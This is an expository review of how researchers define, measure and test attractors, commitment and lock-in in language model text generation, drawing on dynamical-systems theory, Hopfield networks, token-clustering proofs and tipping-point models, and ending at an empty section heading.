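# Attractor dynamics and commitment in language model generation: how lock-in is defined, measured and tested

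## What it would mean for a model to lock into a commitment

A language model continues text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, sampling one, and repeating the process. Researchers who record a model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it generates text, increasingly describe their findings in terms from dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies how a state changes over time. They say that a model "falls into an attractor" or "commits" to an answer when its internal states stop moving among possible continuations and settle on one.

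In a typical example from *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), Akarlar gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the opening "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" twenty times, with some randomness in the choice of words. Three continuations were counted as correct because they answered Naypyidaw, and 17 were counted as wrong, with answers such as Yangon, the country's largest city. A run that had written "Yangon" went on to describe Yangon. Akarlar interprets this as the run falling into one of two basins inside the model. But there may be a simpler explanation. Text that names Yangon most naturally continues with facts about Yangon, so any competent text predictor would continue the same way. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what moves when a model generates text and what it means to say that this motion has an attractor.

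### How a model generates text

Almost all current language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that read a text and predict its next token. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, writes out the full procedure using the dimensions of GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2-small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context, the text it can read at once, of at most 1,024 tokens.

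The context enters as a list of tokens. The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The results pass through 12 layers. In each layer an operation called attention lets every position collect information from itself and from earlier positions, as a weighted average, and a small neural network then works on each position separately. Neither operation overwrites the vector it receives; each adds its output to it. The running vector at a position is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is that token's hidden state at that layer. If x stands for the hidden states at all positions, one layer computes

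x' = x + f(x),

where f is the combined effect of the layer's attention and its small network, and the prime marks the next value.

The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, giving a token with score z a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, a setting the user chooses. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If the top token's logit is 1 higher than the next token's, the top token is about 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. As T goes to zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. The sampler draws a token and appends it to the context, then the model runs again on the longer text.

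Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because a mask gives every later position a weight of zero. Pakniyat derives from this that a new token never changes the hidden states of the tokens before it, at any layer, as long as the text still fits in the context. Software can therefore store two vectors, a key and a value, for each past position in each layer and attention head, and compute only the new position. Pakniyat proves that using this store, called the key-value cache, gives the same scores as processing the whole text afresh. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) notes that an ordinary model only appends to the cache, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) adds that the old cache and the sampled token together determine the new cache.

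So chance enters only when the model draws a token. Two runs from the same prompt have identical internal states until they draw different tokens. Akarlar confirmed that the runs that ended right and the runs that ended wrong had exactly the same output probabilities before the first draw.

Since the cache is a function of the text, pasting a half-finished answer into a fresh session reproduces the same internal states (rounding errors aside), whether the model or a person wrote the words. In an undisturbed run, the text so far therefore determines any intention the model could have.

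### Two directions of motion

Researchers can follow hidden states across the layers of a single pass or from one generated token to the next. Pakniyat rightly complains that control-theoretic papers routinely conflate the two, since almost nothing that holds for one holds for the other.

When layers are treated as time steps, the full state is the residual stream at every position, which is 76,800 numbers for a 100-token text in GPT-2-small. The state evolves deterministically, but each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step. The updates stop after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the state has settled. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, puts that number between 6 and about 100 and concludes that concepts about long-run behavior, such as attractors, need finite-time versions here.

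Across tokens, the full state is the whole context, or equivalently the cache that the context determines, and it grows with each token. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) calls this "shift-and-grow" dynamics and contrasts it with the fixed-size states of classical control theory. *When control meets large language models* (2026) keeps the same formulation. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a recurrent network, meaning one that feeds its state back to itself, with no upper limit on the size of its state. Because the state gets longer at every step, it can never return to an earlier one. Farid correctly concludes that the terms "loop" and "attractor", when applied across tokens, can only refer to a projection of the state, such as the most recent tokens. When a model writes one sentence over and over, the full state is new each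 time and only the end of it repeats.

One exception arises when a text outgrows the context, because the software may then drop the oldest tokens. The number of possible contexts is then finite, and Pakniyat shows that greedy decoding must end in a cycle, since some context must eventually recur and the output repeats exactly from there. This result doesn't explain the repetition loops that users see, although Pakniyat offers it as the explanation. For GPT-2-small, the number of possible contexts has more than 4,800 digits, so the theorem allows the model to run for longer than any computer will exist before it starts to cycle. The loops that users see start far sooner, so they must have another cause.

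Experimenters usually record much less than either full state. They take the newest token's hidden state at one layer and track how it changes from token to token. This sequence is not a closed system, because its next value also depends on which token the sampler draws and on everything in the cache. Two contexts with the same recorded vector may therefore have different ones at the next step. Akarlar defines basins in this kind of space, positing a map from one layer's residual stream to itself that includes feedback from the sampled token. Strictly speaking, no such map exists, because the recorded vector does not determine the next one. Akarlar acknowledges this with the phrase "effective dynamics", and a claim about such dynamics needs separate evidence that the unrecorded part of the state does not explain the observed behavior.

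### Attractors, basins and the map tanh(2x)

A rule x' = F(x) turns a state x into the next state x'. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. A cycle is a finite set of states that the rule visits repeatedly in the same order. A fixed point or cycle is an attractor if nearby trajectories converge to it, so that the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it, and the boundary between two basins separates starting states that lead to different attractors. A metastable state is one that the system stays in for a long time but eventually leaves.

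The rule x' = tanh(2x) illustrates nearly all of this. The function tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Starting from x = 0.1, the next values are 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936 and 0.954, and the sequence converges to a fixed point at about 0.9575. Starting from −0.1 gives the same values with negative signs, converging to about −0.9575. Zero is also a fixed point, but it is unstable and forms the boundary between the two basins.

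If we subtract 0.3 from the state when it reaches 0.636, it drops to 0.336 and then climbs through 0.586 and 0.825 towards the same end point as before, a step or two late. If we subtract 0.7 instead, the state drops below zero to −0.064. It then moves through −0.127, −0.249 and −0.461 towards −0.9575, and the rule never brings it back above zero.

The slope of the map explains the difference, because near a fixed point each step multiplies a small displacement by the slope there. The slope at zero is 2, so displacements double at each step. At 0.9575 it is about 0.17, so each step removes about five sixths of a displacement. For states with many components, the same test uses the matrix of all partial slopes. Farid states the condition for displacements to die out, which is that every eigenvalue of that matrix (the factor by which it stretches one of its own special directions) must have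 a size below 1. Displacements in such states commonly die out in some directions but not in others. In an idealised model of attention across layers, *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) finds that tokens form clusters whose internal deformations die out, but that nothing reverses a rotation of a whole cluster. A report that "the state returned" therefore needs to specify the direction of the push.

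If the sign is reversed, giving x' = −tanh(2x), the state ends up alternating between 0.9575 and −0.9575, which is an attracting cycle of length two. If a random kick is instead added to the original map at every step, its two end states become metastable. The effects of most kicks fade, but sooner or later a rare large kick, or a run of small ones in the same direction, carries the state across zero. Text generation above temperature zero has kicks of this kind at every token, so it is hardly ever right to claim permanent capture across tokens, and better to ask how long the state holds.

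Two other rules matter because they can look like attraction. Under x' = x, the state stays wherever it is, even after a push, so no value draws nearby states toward it. Under x' = u, the state copies an outside input u, regardless of its own previous value. The table shows the result when each system rests at 0.9575, receives one push, and runs for ten steps.

| Rule | No push | Pushed down by 0.3 | Pushed down by 1.2 |
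|---|---|---|---|
| x' = tanh(2x) | 0.9575 | 0.9575 | −0.9575 |
| x' = x | 0.9575 | 0.6575 | −0.2425 |
| x' = u, with u held at 0.9575 | 0.9575 | 0.9575 | 0.9575 |

All three systems stay the same when undisturbed, so a lack of change doesn't help tell them apart. The system that merely follows its input also recovers from a small push, and does so faster than the true attractor. Only the combination in the top row, where a small push fades and a large one has a lasting effect, requires a system with more than one stable state of its own.

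*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026), a preprint that compares brain recordings with language models, defines its terms to reflect these distinctions. It fits recorded states with the equation x' = Ax + Bu + noise, in which A describes what the system does by itself and B describes what the input does to it. As an eigenvalue of A rises towards 1, disturbances fade more slowly. The paper calls this persistence and notes that it is not in itself a stronger pull towards any state. The toy maps are consistent with this, since the pure memory has a slope of 1 and the attractor has a slope of 0.17. The paper also notes that a chain of stages with no feedback will converge if its input stays constant, and it reserves the word attractor for states that trajectories have been shown to converge towards.

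The architecture suggests which imitation of an attractor to expect across layers and which to expect across tokens. Across layers, each step adds to the existing vector, so where the additions are small, the residual stream behaves much like x' = x and successive states are similar by construction. Across tokens, each new position starts from the embedding of the newest token and gets information about earlier tokens only through attention to the context, which is closer to x' = u, with the text as u. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) attributes the short-range momentum of hidden states to the local continuity of human prose, which the model has learned to predict, and notes that the model recomputes from the full context at every position. Hidden states can therefore move steadily in one direction without an attractor pulling them.

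### Commitment, lock-in and exploration

Commitment here means the point after which the model's eventual answer or course no longer changes under ordinary continuation. Lock-in also requires that a moderate push leave the outcome unchanged. In the toy map, a run at state 0.1 will end at 0.9575 if left alone, but a push of 0.15 overturns that outcome. The effect of the same push on a state near 0.95 disappears within a few steps, so the run is committed from the start but locks in only later.

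The opposite of lock-in is exploratory distributed activity, in which states and probability stay spread over several continuations and small changes can still alter the outcome. Both conditions are necessary, because a model may spread its probability over a dozen phrasings of the same answer, so that small changes alter the wording but not the answer.

Published usage is much looser than this. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines commitment as the point in the token sequence after which the ranking of possible answers by probability stops changing. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), "belief commitment" is a sharp rise in the answer's probability near the top of the network, measured by reading that probability at intermediate layers of a single pass. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) describes a generator that keeps several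 upcoming positions provisional, and uses "commitment" and "locking" for draft positions reaching their final tokens. Neuroscientists use "commitment" for the moment when a choice becomes fixed in the brain and available to guide action. None of these usages is wrong, but a result about one kind of commitment is not evidence about the others.

### Four claims of rising strength

Statements that a model has locked in usually amount to one of four claims, each of which asks for more than the one before.

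1. Predictability: an observer can forecast the outcome from the current state.
2. Stability: from this point on, the favoured outcome no longer changes.
3. Convergence: runs that arrive in different states move towards the same states.
4. Return: a state that someone has displaced goes back to where it was heading.

An outcome can be predictable before a model has committed to it, just as a forecaster can predict rain before it is certain. A probe, a simple statistical model trained on hidden states, can pick up such tendencies. Akarlar's probe used the hidden state at the end of each prompt, before the model had generated any of the answer, to predict how often the model would go wrong on that prompt. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.776 with the actual error rates over 61 prompts. On an opening about the Amazon flowing through Europe, ten of twenty runs went right and ten went wrong,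 all from the same hidden state. That state contained good information about the odds of an error but none about which runs would go wrong. Within single categories of prompt, the correlation was no longer statistically significant, so the probe had mostly learned to distinguish kinds of question.

Zhang and colleagues define commitment as a preference that stays stable over time, for questions with a yes-or-no answer. At each token they compute the probability that the model would continue with each answer, adding up the different wordings of the same answer, and take the logarithm of the ratio. Commitment occurs at the earliest token where the eventual answer leads by at least 2 on this scale, about 88 per cent against 12, and keeps its lead until a reader could see the answer in the text. This point can only be identified in retrospect, once the final answer is known. A model can also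 commit early and firmly to a wrong answer, and the timing alone does not show how easily the preference could be changed. In a small pilot, Zhang and colleagues perturbed the residual stream during generation. The logarithm shifted slightly, but the leading answer rarely changed, and the answers the model went on to write did not reliably flip. They conclude that the preference is locally sensitive to such perturbations, and they do not claim causal control over the final answer.

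Many informal demonstrations of lock-in stop a greedy run halfway, restart it from that point, and find that it always ends in the same answer. This tells us nothing about commitment, because greedy decoding is deterministic. The restart reproduces the rest of the run word for word, whether the model was certain or nearly undecided. Restarting with random sampling, or looking directly at the probabilities, does provide information.

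*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) shows that an answer can be extracted from a model before the model has settled on it, so predictability does not imply stability. The experiment cuts a written chain of reasoning at successive points, gives a model the part so far, and asks for an immediate answer. It counts the model as committed only from the earliest cut after which every later answer is correct, so a model that has settled on a wrong answer counts as uncommitted. Models often answered correctly from the prompt alone, then lost the right answer after reading part of the reasoning, and became stable only near the end.

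Convergence means that two or more runs that differ, by a paraphrase of the prompt or an early random choice, get closer by some measure of distance as they proceed. The rule x' = u meets this condition trivially. If two runs end up writing nearly the same sentences, their hidden states will be close because their inputs are close, whatever the internal dynamics. Convergence is therefore evidence about the internal dynamics only to the extent that the states come together more than the words do.

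Calling a state or path an attractor implies that the model returns to it after being displaced, and testing this requires an intervention. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) tested it across layers by displacing the residual stream partway through the network. The displaced states moved back towards the average path, but how much they did so depended on the layer and on where they had been moved. These results support little more than the paper's own term, "attractor-like". A test of return across tokens must also account for the text already generated, which remains in the context after the intervention.

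### The rival explanation: the model rereads its own words

A model may stay on course without any attraction among its internal states, because its input at each step includes everything it has written so far. Once it has written "Yangon", that word is part of the input at every later step, and the model predicts what usually follows. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) describes the network as a "stateless feed-forward map" that has a memory only because its output is returned to its input. On this view, a commitment is a property of the text written so far.

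A model can seem to have made a fixed choice when it has only reread its earlier answers and avoided contradicting them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a chatbot playing twenty questions, which has to think of an object without naming it. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the paper argues that the chatbot picks nothing. Each answer rules out some objects, later answers are consistent with the earlier ones, and the range narrows until the chatbot names an object that fits. If a user regenerates the final reveal, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

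The architecture allows a model to hold a commitment it has not written down. The text might determine a particular object without mentioning it, and the cache might then carry that object forward. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models do this. If a model holds exactly one hidden value from a complete set of candidates, its probabilities of answering "yes" to each candidate must sum to one. The paper reports that models fail such tests, which supports the view that whatever keeps them consistent is in the visible text.

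Long tasks provide another kind of evidence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models carrying out many simple steps in a row make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context, an effect called self-conditioning. Gemma3 12B, an open Google model, performed significantly better when the context kept only the most recent turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the effect as independent of model size from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and adds that it disappears when the model reasons at length before answering. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) agrees that larger models are also affected, but objects that the evidence comes from histories planted by experimenters, in tasks with no outside world that could also have gone wrong. These results match what rereading predicts, which is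 that removing the bad text makes the model less likely to continue on the bad course. Farid reaches the same conclusion about repetition loops, where the trap is "stored in the context".

Generated words both record what the model has computed and influence what it computes next. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that hidden states shift at phrases that signal recall, before any of the recalled detail appears. Once written, such a phrase is part of the input to every later step. A sharp turn in the internal trajectory may therefore reflect only the arrival of an influential word.

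The two explanations differ very little for an undisturbed run, because the internal states are a function of the text, and a table of texts and probabilities would describe the behaviour completely. Applying the word attractor to the recent tokens themselves, as in a repetition loop, is also compatible with the rereading account. The explanations differ over a stronger thesis, that the internal states would stay on the same course even if the text did not keep them there. Only an experiment that makes the internal states inconsistent with the text can test that thesis.

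The cleaner version keeps the text fixed and changes the model's hidden states. Experimenters run the model twice on the same prescribed tokens, so neither run generates its own. In one run, they replace a hidden state with the corresponding state from a run that was leading to a different answer, a technique called activation patching. They then track the difference between the two runs over the next tokens, and repeat this with patches of different strengths, for instance mixtures of the old and new states.

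The table of toy maps gives three predictions. If the text alone determines the states, weak and strong patches both fade and the states return to their original course. If the cache simply stores whatever enters it, both patches have lasting effects in proportion to their size. This could happen because an altered entry stays in the cache and later positions keep attending to it. If the internal states have attractors, patches below a threshold fade, while a patch above it switches the run to the other answer and keeps it there, even though all the text still supports the original one. Recovery from a weak patch fits both the first and third predictions, so papers that report only this have not shown an attractor.

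The complementary experiment changes the words and keeps the states, for example by leaving "Naypyidaw" in the text but using the keys and values from a run that wrote "Yangon", or by paraphrasing an early passage without changing the later cache entries. If the model stays on the same course, the visible words were not what kept it there. Shortening the context, as in the work on self-conditioning, does not separate the two, because it removes the old words together with the states computed from them. It can show that the cause is in the context, but not whether the words or the states carry it.

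Both designs have to control the generated text. If the patched run can generate freely, it will eventually produce a different token, and after that both explanations predict that the runs will diverge and stay apart. Akarlar lists this among the limitations of the Myanmar experiment and its companions, explaining that the first divergent token changes the input to every later step, so the method measures the consequences of the fork rather than the fork itself.

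## What theory proves about attraction in transformers

Mathematicians and physicists have proved that attention can pull vectors together and that attractors exist in some simplified transformers. Most of these results describe how states change across layers, while claims about commitment usually concern changes across tokens. The proofs also omit parts of real transformers, so how far they support such claims depends on which parts they omit.

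### Attention as memory retrieval

A Hopfield network is a memory that completes damaged patterns. It holds a set of stored vectors, starts from a state that resembles one of them, and updates the state repeatedly until it settles. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced a version that takes a state s and stored patterns x₁ to x_N and computes

s' = p₁x₁ + … + p_N x_N, where p = softmax(βx₁·s, …, βx_N·s).

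The new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns, with the most weight on the patterns that best match the old state. The inverse temperature β controls how much of the weight goes to the best match. β is unrelated to the sampling temperature T that a user chooses.

A stored pattern x₁ is almost a fixed point if it matches itself better than it matches any other pattern, by a margin of at least Δ, and βΔ is large. When the state equals x₁, every other pattern gets at most exp(−βΔ) times the weight of x₁. Nearly all the weight then falls on x₁, so the update returns nearly x₁. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that a well-separated pattern has a fixed point close to it, that nearby states converge to this point, and that a single update usually brings the state very close. They also prove that the steps shrink to zero as the updates continue, which rules out cycles.

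The smallest example has two stored patterns, (1, 0) and (0, 1). After one update the two components of the state add up to 1, so their difference d determines the state, and the rule becomes d' = tanh(βd/2). At β = 4 this is the map tanh(2x) from the previous section, which has two attractors, at about ±0.9575. The stored pattern (1, 0) has d = 1, so the attractor lies near the pattern but not on it. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) attributes this offset to the softmax, which never gives a pattern a weight of exactly zero, and shows that sparse alternatives can retrieve patterns exactly. When β is below 2, attention is not sharp enough to create separate basins. The slope at d = 0 is then less than 1, the two attractors disappear, and every starting state ends at the average of the patterns.

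Ramsauer and colleagues use "metastable" unusually, to describe fixed points near the average of several similar patterns. States that start near such a point converge to it and stay there, so the point is an attractor in the ordinary sense.

If the keys are the stored patterns and the query is the state, one attention computation in a transformer is exactly one Hopfield update followed by multiplication by another matrix. But a Hopfield network repeats the update with the same patterns, whereas a transformer layer performs it once and adds the result to the residual stream, and the next layer uses different keys and queries. The equivalence therefore doesn't show that a transformer's state converges over many steps.

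In a language model, the stored patterns are the keys, which come from the tokens in the context. An attention head that "retrieves a memory" therefore retrieves something from the text so far, which is the same as the rereading explanation. The proposal that a model's weights hold memorised facts as basins is separate and needs its own evidence.

### Tokens as particles that attract each other

A second body of theory tracks all the tokens of a text through the layers of a single pass. It treats each token's vector as a particle on a sphere, because normalisation keeps the vectors at a fixed length, and it treats depth as continuous time. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, give token k the equation of motion

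dx_k/dt = P_k( Σ_{j≤k} a_kj V x_j ), with a_kj proportional to exp(β Qx_k · Kx_j).

Q, K and V are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and for each token k the weights a_kj add up to 1. P_k removes the part of the sum that points along x_k, so x_k turns without changing its length. The causal mask stops the sum at k. With full attention, as in models that read a whole text at once, the sum would include every token.

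Two tokens are enough to show why clusters form. Let Q, K and V all be the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The first token can attend only to itself and doesn't move. If the second token is at an angle θ from the first, the angle changes at the rate

dθ/dt = −sin θ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos θ))).

This is negative for every angle between 0 and 180 degrees, so the second token always turns towards the first. As it gets closer, its attention weight on the first token also increases.

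The same formula explains why clusters can be metastable. When the two tokens are at right angles, the second gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + exp(β)). That is 0.27 at β = 1 but only 0.00012 at β = 9, so the pull is about 2,200 times weaker. With sharp attention, neighbouring tokens quickly merge into clusters that barely attract each other. These clusters eventually merge too, but that can take an extremely long time.

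Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, proved the first clustering results of this kind for transformers with the same weights at every depth. They showed that the kind of limit the tokens converge to depends on the eigenvalues of V. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) covers clustering at any temperature in three or more dimensions and proves exponentially fast convergence when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. According to Karagodin and colleagues, earlier rigorous results mostly required Q, K and V to be multiples of the identity.

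Under causal masking, later tokens cannot pull on earlier ones. The proofs for full attention rely on a single quantity that steadily increases as the system evolves. This quantity is not available with the mask, but mathematicians can instead analyse the tokens one at a time, in order. Karagodin and colleagues prove that if V is the identity, then for any Q and K and almost any starting positions, every token converges to the position of the first one.

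A model that reached this limit would be useless, since its final state would depend only on the first token. Karagodin and colleagues report that they rarely see the full collapse in simulations. In one run with 200 tokens on a circle and β = 64, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and hardly moved until at least time 500. Their simulations suggest that tokens that start in distinctive positions become the cores of such clusters, but the argument is mostly numerical.

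When V is not the identity, the tokens' limiting behavior depends mainly on its largest eigenvalue. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that if V has distinct positive eigenvalues, the tokens end in two clusters, at opposite ends of the direction that V stretches most. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, prove a version of this in which the matrices may change with depth. They require a positive largest eigenvalue and show that the conclusion generally fails without one. V must also be symmetric and keep the same eigenvectors at every depth, and ordinary training imposes neither condition. In this limit, each token's final position holds only one bit of information, which of the two clusters it joined, so anything else a network computes has to come from the period before the limit.

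Nguyen and colleagues also give a one-dimensional example, dx/dt = (1 − x²)(x − r), in which the point r divides states that move to 1 from states that move to −1. If r is fixed, almost every state goes to 1 or −1, but if r moves back and forth fast enough, a state can stay trapped in between. Layers with different weights could move the boundary between clusters in this way, so a state that one layer sends towards a cluster may not reach it.

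### How long the clusters last

*Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) proves that a very large number of tokens spread almost evenly over the sphere will stay close to a family of metastable arrangements with a regular structure. Other work shows that tokens already close to a clustered arrangement stay in it for an exponentially long time. Karagodin and colleagues point out that the clusters proved to form are looser than those proved to last, so the second result doesn't cover the clusters in the first. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) reviews this work and adds that the choice of normalisation changes how fast tokens contract.

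The most explicit lifetime comes from *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*. Its central quantity is the overlap gap Δ, which measures how much more similar a token is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. If there are N tokens in N dimensions, attention outside a token's own cluster is at most of order N exp(−β√N Δ). For small clusters, this leakage gives a lifetime of about

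τ ~ exp(β√N Δ) / (γN),

where γ is the share of each new vector that comes from attention. Take the formula at face value with β = 1, Δ = 0.5 and the paper's γ of 0.3. The lifetime is then about 5 updates for 100 tokens, 180 for 400 tokens, and a million for 1,600 tokens. Simulations with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens fit the predicted exponential growth.

The √N in the exponent comes from the number of dimensions, which the calculation sets equal to the number of tokens, so the result does not show that a model locks in more firmly as its text gets longer. In a real model the width is fixed, and additional tokens only add competitors for attention. The paper says its result is not expected to hold in the same form if the dimension stays finite while the number of tokens grows. The calculation also leaves out the causal mask, the feedforward networks and the learned query, key and value matrices.

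Within its assumptions, the paper finds several attractors and a threshold between them. Small disturbances inside a cluster die out, but a large enough random disturbance breaks a big cluster into many small ones. The outcome depends on β times the square of the disturbance's size, so sharper attention makes a large cluster easier to break. The result shows both convergence and return across layers, but for groups of tokens rather than for an answer.

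### Training can undo the clustering

All the results above take the weights as given. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) fix the attention weights and train only each layer's small feedforward network, with a penalty on large weights. They find that the tokens cluster in the early layers, stay clustered through most of the middle layers, and can leave the clusters near the end.

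The penalty helps explain the timing. Letting attention gather the tokens adds nothing to the penalty, while moving them away from a cluster takes large weights, which increase it. If the feedforward networks pushed tokens out early, attention would have many layers to pull them back. Pushing them out only near the output, where their position affects the training loss, adds less to the penalty.

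Isobe and colleagues prove results for two extremes of training. If the tokens start in the clustered state, a single training step is enough to make them escape near the last layers. For weights that exactly minimise the training objective, they prove a bound showing that the tokens stay near a cluster through the interior layers. They have only simulations for the training in between. Their model assumes that the attention matrix is symmetric and the same at every layer, that the number of tokens is effectively infinite, and that random noise disturbs every token as it moves.

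A plateau in the middle layers does not show that the output is locked in, because hidden states can stay almost unchanged for many layers and then move substantially just before the model computes its scores. Measurements on trained models also give little support to the idea that layers simply contract all disturbances. Farid finds that training makes each layer of Pythia, a family of open models, stretch small disturbances more, while the directions stretched by successive layers become less aligned. Theories that treat layers as contractions towards concepts have to account for this result.

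### Feeding the average token back in

Theory about generation itself has to deal with sampling and with a growing context. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removes both. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one input vector x and computes its probabilities for the next token. Instead of drawing a token, the procedure averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and puts this average in place of x. In symbols,

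x' = Σ_t p_t(x) e_t, with p(x) = softmax(z(x)/T),

where e_t is the embedding of token t and z(x) are the model's logits. The new vector replaces the old one, so the state always has the same size. For Qwen2.5-0.5B it has 896 components. The rule is deterministic and never changes, which means that the textbook definitions of fixed points, cycles and basins apply without adjustment.

If we remove the transformer between input and output and pass x straight through, the rule becomes the Hopfield update with token embeddings as the stored patterns. Each step then lowers an energy by at least half the squared length of the step, so the system cannot cycle between states. This argument requires a model that uses the same embeddings for input and output, as Qwen2.5-0.5B does. In such a model, any cycle of more than one state depends on the transformer.

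Temperature matters through the derivative of the map, which Jones splits into three factors: 1/T, the spread of the embeddings of the tokens that compete for the next position, and the network's response to a change in its input. At a high enough temperature, the map provably shrinks all distances, so every starting point leads to the same fixed point. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, this guarantee begins somewhere above T = 2,700, far beyond any setting people use. As T approaches zero, the rule approaches greedy choice, which has finitely many outputs and so must eventually repeat. In between, Jones finds both repeating loops and chaos, in which tiny differences between states grow. In four long temperature sweeps, the chaos lay between about T = 0.63 and T = 1.9.

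Jones often adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, a technique called steering. When one such vector is about 6.4 per cent of the typical length of a state and T is near 0.7, the same model with the same prompt has two stable loops. From one starting vector, the most probable tokens are "is it is it", and from another they form paragraph after paragraph beginning "The existence". For selected cases, Jones uses arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds to prove that attracting loops exist in the full transformer, including a pair that coexist at the same settings. These are the only results in this area that prove attraction for a complete pretrained language model.

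Rounding errors gave an unplanned test of whether text returns to a loop after a small disturbance. Jones ran the same loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped the calculations, which alters the last digits of the results. The text eventually differed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. This is the expected pattern, because small errors die out near an attracting loop.

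Jones also finds metastability. When a slight change of steering destroys a loop, the state still lingers where the loop used to be. Before running the tests, Jones used the model's derivatives to predict how long the state would linger. The predictions were accurate to within one pass around the loop in 42 of 48 cases.

Jones states that ordinary generation, which appends a definite token and keeps the old ones, is a different system. The fed-back vector also mixes several tokens. In the "existence" loop, the token "existence" has a probability of only 0.21 at its turn, so most of the vector comes from other tokens. The loops show that output and input can sustain each other, but not that hidden states would persist if the input stopped supporting them.

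Jones also tested whether the loop's behaviour predicts the accuracy of ordinary sampled answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose loop was chaotic. After adjustment for problem difficulty, it was 0.15 points more accurate on those prompts, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to 1.7. So far there is no sign that chaos in the averaged loop makes ordinary answers less reliable.

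### Johnson and Huo's competing outputs

*Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) instead keeps the growing context but reduces the model to one attention head. The head averages the vectors of the words so far, giving more weight to words that match the latest one. It then outputs the word whose vector has the largest dot product with this average. Johnson and Huo ask when the output will switch from a good word G to a bad word B.

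Let P be the vector of a prompt that favours G. After n copies of G, the average is proportional to exp(P·G) P + n exp(G·G) G. Setting its dot products with G and B equal gives the tipping point

n* = exp(P·G − G·G) × (P·G − P·B) / (G·B − G·G).

Suppose that P·G = 2, P·B = 1, G·G = 1 and G·B = 1.2. Then n* is 13.6, so the head writes G fourteen times and then switches to B. The prompt favours G, but each new G slightly favours B, and the accumulated copies eventually outweigh the prompt. Raising P·G alone to 3 delays the switch until after 74 copies. If B also matches itself better than it matches G, the head keeps writing B forever. Johnson and Huo therefore call B a stable attractor and G a metastable one.

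The formula is exact for this head, but it describes an effect of accumulated text: the head's only memory is the words it has written, and n* counts those words. The head is a simple model of the rereading explanation, and it shows that text alone can produce a delayed, abrupt switch. The switch requires G·B to exceed G·G, which is possible only if B is longer than G, so it cannot happen on the unit sphere used in the clustering theorems, where all vectors have the same length.

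Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, apply the formula to six models with 124 to 410 million parameters. They represent good and bad answers by averaging hidden states over six phrases of each kind. The formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 cases, excluding two close to the boundary. With all 18 included, it was right in 16, while always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13. A three-case advantage is weak evidence, especially since the same few prompts recur across related models. The prediction also uses the first token the model generates, which is already part of the answer.

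A later extension by Huo and Johnson (2026), *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, keeps a finite number of layers and describes the switch as a state crossing the boundary between two output basins. It classifies 19 of 21 cases correctly, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. In an example with GPT-2, the output still fell into repetition, though with different words, after they removed the feedforward networks and then the normalisation. This suggests that attention alone can cause a switch. The paper doesn't establish basins in the strict sense, because the boundary is just where two dot products are equal, and nobody has displaced a state near it to see whether it returns.

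In the journal version, *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, Johnson and Huo (2026) report that the gap between the competing dot products grows by a factor of up to 617 from the first layer to the second-to-last. Vector length probably accounts for part of this growth, since residual stream vectors generally get longer with depth, and a dot product becomes 100 times larger when both vectors become ten times longer. However, Huo and Johnson report that in Pythia-12B the gap grew much more than for a factual control.

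### Models that repeat one block

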